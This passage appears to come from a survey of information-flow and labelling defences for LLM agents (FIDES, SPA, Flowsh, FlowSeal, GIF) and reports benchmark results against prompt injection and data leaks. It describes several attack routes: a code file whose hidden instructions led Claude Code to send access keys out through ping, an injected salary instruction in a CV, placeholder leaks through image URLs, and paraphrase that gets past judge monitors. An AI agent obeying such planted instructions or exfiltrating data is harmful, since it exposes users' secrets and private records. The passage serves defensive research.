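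When Costa and colleagues tested agents based on GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none succeeded once they turned on policy checks. The checks also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Workplace chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, one label for the whole context | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
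| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding variables recovered part of the loss everywhere except travel, where the policies allowed many tools to run after the agent had read untrusted text. Some of the remaining failures happened because the model confused variable names. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Other failures were intended, since many banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

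In these tests, FIDES hid data only because it was untrusted. The results are therefore good evidence about prompt injection, but they don't show how many tasks an agent could complete if the software hid private data, such as Pell's diagnosis, from it.

Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, which extends FIDES by telling the planner about the labels and policies so that it can avoid actions the software would block. They argue that the usual comparison with agents that have no labels is unfair, because a real agent of that kind would have to ask a person before every consequential action. Using o4-mini on AgentDojo, FIDES completed 75.7% of tasks and needed 36.8 approvals in total, while Prudentia completed 73.2% and needed 19.2.

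Part of the saving came from letting users mark a source as trusted once. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can trust the email instead of approving ten actions. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar shortcut for private data, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation.

### Planning before reading

Girrens and Wang's SPA makes the planner write a complete plan before any tool runs. Software then checks the labels of every step and rejects the whole plan if any tool call would break a rule. The planner gets no second attempt, so an attacker can't use feedback from the check to improve a bad plan.

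Because the plan is complete, the software can also check what each action depends on. It can therefore catch the leak in which an agent requests a form only for customers with diabetes:

> If Pell has diabetes, request form A from the public website.

SPA gives everything inside an "if" the label of the condition:

> readers(action) = readers(condition) ∩ readers(data used in the action).

The website isn't on the diagnosis's list, so the software rejects the plan before looking up the diagnosis. An outsider would see no request, whether or not Pell has diabetes. FIDES doesn't guarantee protection against this kind of leak. SPA treats loops in the same way, because the number of repetitions can also reveal information.

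SPA keeps labels on stored results too. If Pell's diagnosis was stored on Monday, Tuesday's planner receives only a description of the stored item. The item gets its original label back when a plan uses it. The operator has to trust the user's request, the labels, each tool's policy and the software that links tool names to programs. SPA doesn't address side channels in the underlying computer system.

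Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4 nano. With the label checks on, none of 949 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 29.0% of ordinary tasks, down from 53.0% without the checks. In a version where tasks continued over several requests, 0.2% of attacks counted as successes and the checks reduced task completion from 62.5% to 35.3%.

Planning first provided most of the measured security, since only four of the 949 attacks succeeded even without label checks. The checks rejected about half of all plans, mainly for using untrusted data in an action that required trusted data. An insurer could drop that rule and enforce only the privacy labels, which might reject fewer plans, but Girrens and Wang didn't test this. They also note that they barely tested whether stored data could cause harm later.

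### A labelled command shell

Many agents use a shell, a program that runs typed commands. A short command can start other programs, open hundreds of files and contact several websites, so it is hard to predict what it will do. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, describe a shell that tracks labels while each command runs:

1. The command runs in a sandbox that lets it reach the network only through a monitored proxy.
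2. Software records every file the command opens and every site it contacts, and adds their labels to the command's own label.
3. The proxy checks the current label before it forwards each request.
4. Changes to files stay in a temporary layer until the command ends. The software then applies them or asks the user.
5. Each new or changed file keeps the command's label.

Suppose an agent copies Pell's diagnosis into a compressed file and tries to upload the file a week later in a new conversation. The label is still attached to the file, so the software can stop the upload even though Pell hasn't come up in the new conversation.

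Flowsh guarantees that no file change or network request breaks the policy without approval. This guarantee depends on the labels, the monitoring software and the rest of the user's computer. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the policy let private data leave if the agent had read only trusted data. An operator can remove that exception to catch accidental disclosures, but this leads to more requests for approval.

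The tracking is also coarse. Opening a file counts as reading all of it, even if the command reads none of it, and every output gets the labels of all the inputs.

Kim and colleagues ran GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and programming tasks, which they call knowledge tasks, and on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. They compared Flowsh with an unrestricted sandbox that needed approval for every action it couldn't verify:

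| Setting | Knowledge tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted sandbox with approvals | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Flowsh with approvals | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |
| Flowsh without approvals | 58.8% | 0 | 61.8% | 0 |

The security test was harsher than AgentDojo's because the researchers let the attacker control everything the model wrote once the attacker's text reached it. Without approvals, all 40 attacks on Flowsh failed, while all 51 on the unrestricted sandbox succeeded. This is strong evidence that the protection doesn't depend on the model resisting the attack.

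The insurer's agent would often handle private records together with letters from outsiders, which is the hardest combination. On tasks that involved both private and untrusted data, Flowsh completed 21 of 27 runs with approvals and only 6 of 27 without them. Each command took 0.4 to 1 second, compared with less than 0.1 seconds in the unrestricted sandbox.

### Labels combined with a model judge

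FlowSeal uses its checking model as a judge so that it doesn't have to block every message after the agent has read something private. A code layer allows messages to recipients that the data's owner has approved and blocks messages to those on a blacklist. It consults the judge only about messages to other recipients, and the judge returns "safe" or "blocked".

Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the judge makes a mistake. An attacker who fools the agent therefore still has to get past the judge. The proof also assumes that the records have the right labels and the tools work properly. They did not set out to stop prompt injection.

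They tested the parts separately with an attack that presents the request for private data as shared work on a document. The tasks came from SPR, a benchmark of simulated conversations between agents:

| Version | Protected items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete FlowSeal | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Without the code layer | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Judge always answers "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |
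| Without the special instructions to the agent | 8.8% | 74.4% |

The code layer and the judge are both essential. The judge's main weakness is paraphrase, which also gets past string-level filters, and it sometimes blocks messages that mention a record without revealing anything. The measured leak rates are small, which suggests that the judge usually catches paraphrased data, but they would change with a different judge or attacker.

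The harmless tasks didn't require private data, so they don't show whether FlowSeal allows proper disclosures. In a separate test, the people concerned agreed to share their data whenever an agent asked. Agents with FlowSeal shared 32.7% of the items they should have shared, compared with 61% to 86% under four other defences. Shim and colleagues found that FlowSeal's agents asked for consent less often. At the insurer, Pell's doctor could therefore miss information she has agreed to share.

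Shim and colleagues also state that FIDES leaves all enforcement to the model, so their attacks should work on it. This doesn't match Costa and colleagues' description of FIDES, in which ordinary software checks labels before each tool call. Shim and colleagues didn't test FIDES, so their results don't show which system protects private data better.

### Withholding the value altogether

An operator can avoid much of this machinery by keeping the private value from the model. For example, the insurer can already check a caller's PIN in ordinary software, and similar methods work for other data.

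A **placeholder** is a stand-in such as "[DIAGNOSIS]". The model writes the letter with the placeholder in it, and software fills in the real diagnosis just before sending. This works when the model only has to include the value in the text, but not when Pell asks whether her policy covers treatment for her condition, because the model needs to know the condition to answer.

The software that fills in placeholders has to check where the text is going. Otherwise, a prompt injection could make the model put "[DIAGNOSIS]" in the URL of an external image, and the software would replace it with the actual diagnosis. FIDES avoids this by looking up a variable's label along with its contents before the policy check.

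A separate program can hold passwords and access keys and make requests on the agent's behalf, so that the model never receives them and can't send them anywhere. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that this could have prevented. Instructions hidden in a code file made the agent read access keys and pass them to `ping`, a network command that ran without approval and sent the keys out in a name lookup.

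An attacker might still persuade the agent to use a key it can't see, for example to download every customer's record, so the separate program has to limit which requests it will make. Kim and colleagues suggest a future version of Flowsh that would hold credentials and label responses according to what each credential can open.

The insurer can also limit the model to the data each task needs. To answer a question about a payment, the chatbot might need only the date and amount of one claim. Software should set that limit before the agent reads anything an outsider wrote, because an injected instruction could otherwise make the agent request more. Limiting the data also reduces label creep. In the first example, the agent could write to Pell's doctor only because it hadn't read her PIN.

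### What can still go wrong

Even software that enforces labels perfectly depends on somebody choosing the right ones. Costa and colleagues suggest treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. If a clerk once sent Pell's diagnosis to the wrong customer, that customer would be a permitted reader. Someone might also give the accounts team access to payments for metformin without realising that the payments reveal the diagnosis.

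Approvals are another weak point. According to Kim and colleagues, Anthropic reports that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. This suggests that an approval step protects less in practice than in the Flowsh tests, where an ideal approver rejected every harmful request. Users aren't necessarily wrong to approve so many, since most of the requests may well be harmless. Asking less often should help, but Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether people make better decisions with Flowsh's explanations.

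Labels also stop working when the data leaves the system. If Pell's doctor receives the letter and forwards it to her employer, the insurer's software can't stop it. The same applies if the insurer sends a record to another company's agent, unless that company preserves the label and the insurer trusts it to do so.

Even systems that track data carefully can still leak it through timing. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists side channels among the gaps in CaMeL's protection and warns that timing leaks can persist.

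Blocking an action can also reveal information. A check that uses only labels reveals at most that the agent has read something private, because the decision doesn't depend on the contents. FlowSeal's judge reads the contents, so its decisions could differ between a true statement about Pell and a false one. To limit such leaks, the judge gives a one-word answer with no explanation, but that answer can still reveal one bit.

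### Tracking amounts instead of labels

Label creep would matter less if software could detect that Pell's diagnosis had almost no effect on the sentence about opening hours. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this effect in bits. A model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it. GIF calculates how much small changes to the numbers for one passage in the context would shift the probabilities the model assigns to its next token.

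It treats the passage as a signal and the model as a noisy channel. For a standard channel of this type, the information that gets through is

> ½ × log2 det(I + τAAᵀ).

The matrix A describes how strongly each small change affects the output, and τ is the size of the changes. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the changes have no effect, A and the result are both zero.

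In one example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to that instruction, 27 to the employer's own criteria and 16 to the rest of the context. The software can then single out the hidden instruction instead of treating all of the input as untrusted.

On three benchmarks of prompt injection and privacy leaks, including AgentDojo, GIF flagged nearly all the harmful flows. When Štorek and colleagues had a language model review what GIF had flagged, the combination matched or beat a much more expensive model that judged the flows directly. A small model could estimate the flows in a model up to 200 times larger, so an operator might not need access to the inner workings of a commercial model.

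A computer-checked proof shows that GIF doesn't underestimate the flow from very small changes around a given prompt. Replacing 4071 with another PIN is a much larger change, so the proof doesn't show how well someone could guess Pell's PIN. GIF's bit counts don't measure that either, since a four-digit PIN holds only 13.3 bits but a passage can score 82 because the output is sensitive to it. An operator therefore can't simply subtract GIF's figures from a disclosure budget.

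*Sightline* (2026) also tries to keep only the labels of inputs that affected the output. It removed more unnecessary labels than the seven methods it was compared with, and significantly more than six of them. Under a policy based on trust, it let no attacks through, while GIF and two other methods let some through. But these methods only estimate which inputs affected the output, so they can't guarantee that every necessary label is kept. If the software wrongly estimates that Pell's diagnosis had no effect and drops its label, the agent can send the result to anyone.

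Costa and colleagues describe a safer variation from earlier research. The software estimates which inputs matter, removes the others and has the model write its answer again. The new answer can take a more permissive label because the model wrote it without the removed text. If the estimate is wrong, the answer may be worse, but the removed text can't affect its wording.

Another approach is to limit the damage when labels get lost. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) describes software that marks sensitive values on entry and checks for them on the way out. It also keeps a ledger of how much information the agent could have sent in encodings the software doesn't recognise. Such a ledger could stop an agent from sending out a whole customer database, but like other disclosure budgets, it is less effective at protecting short secrets.
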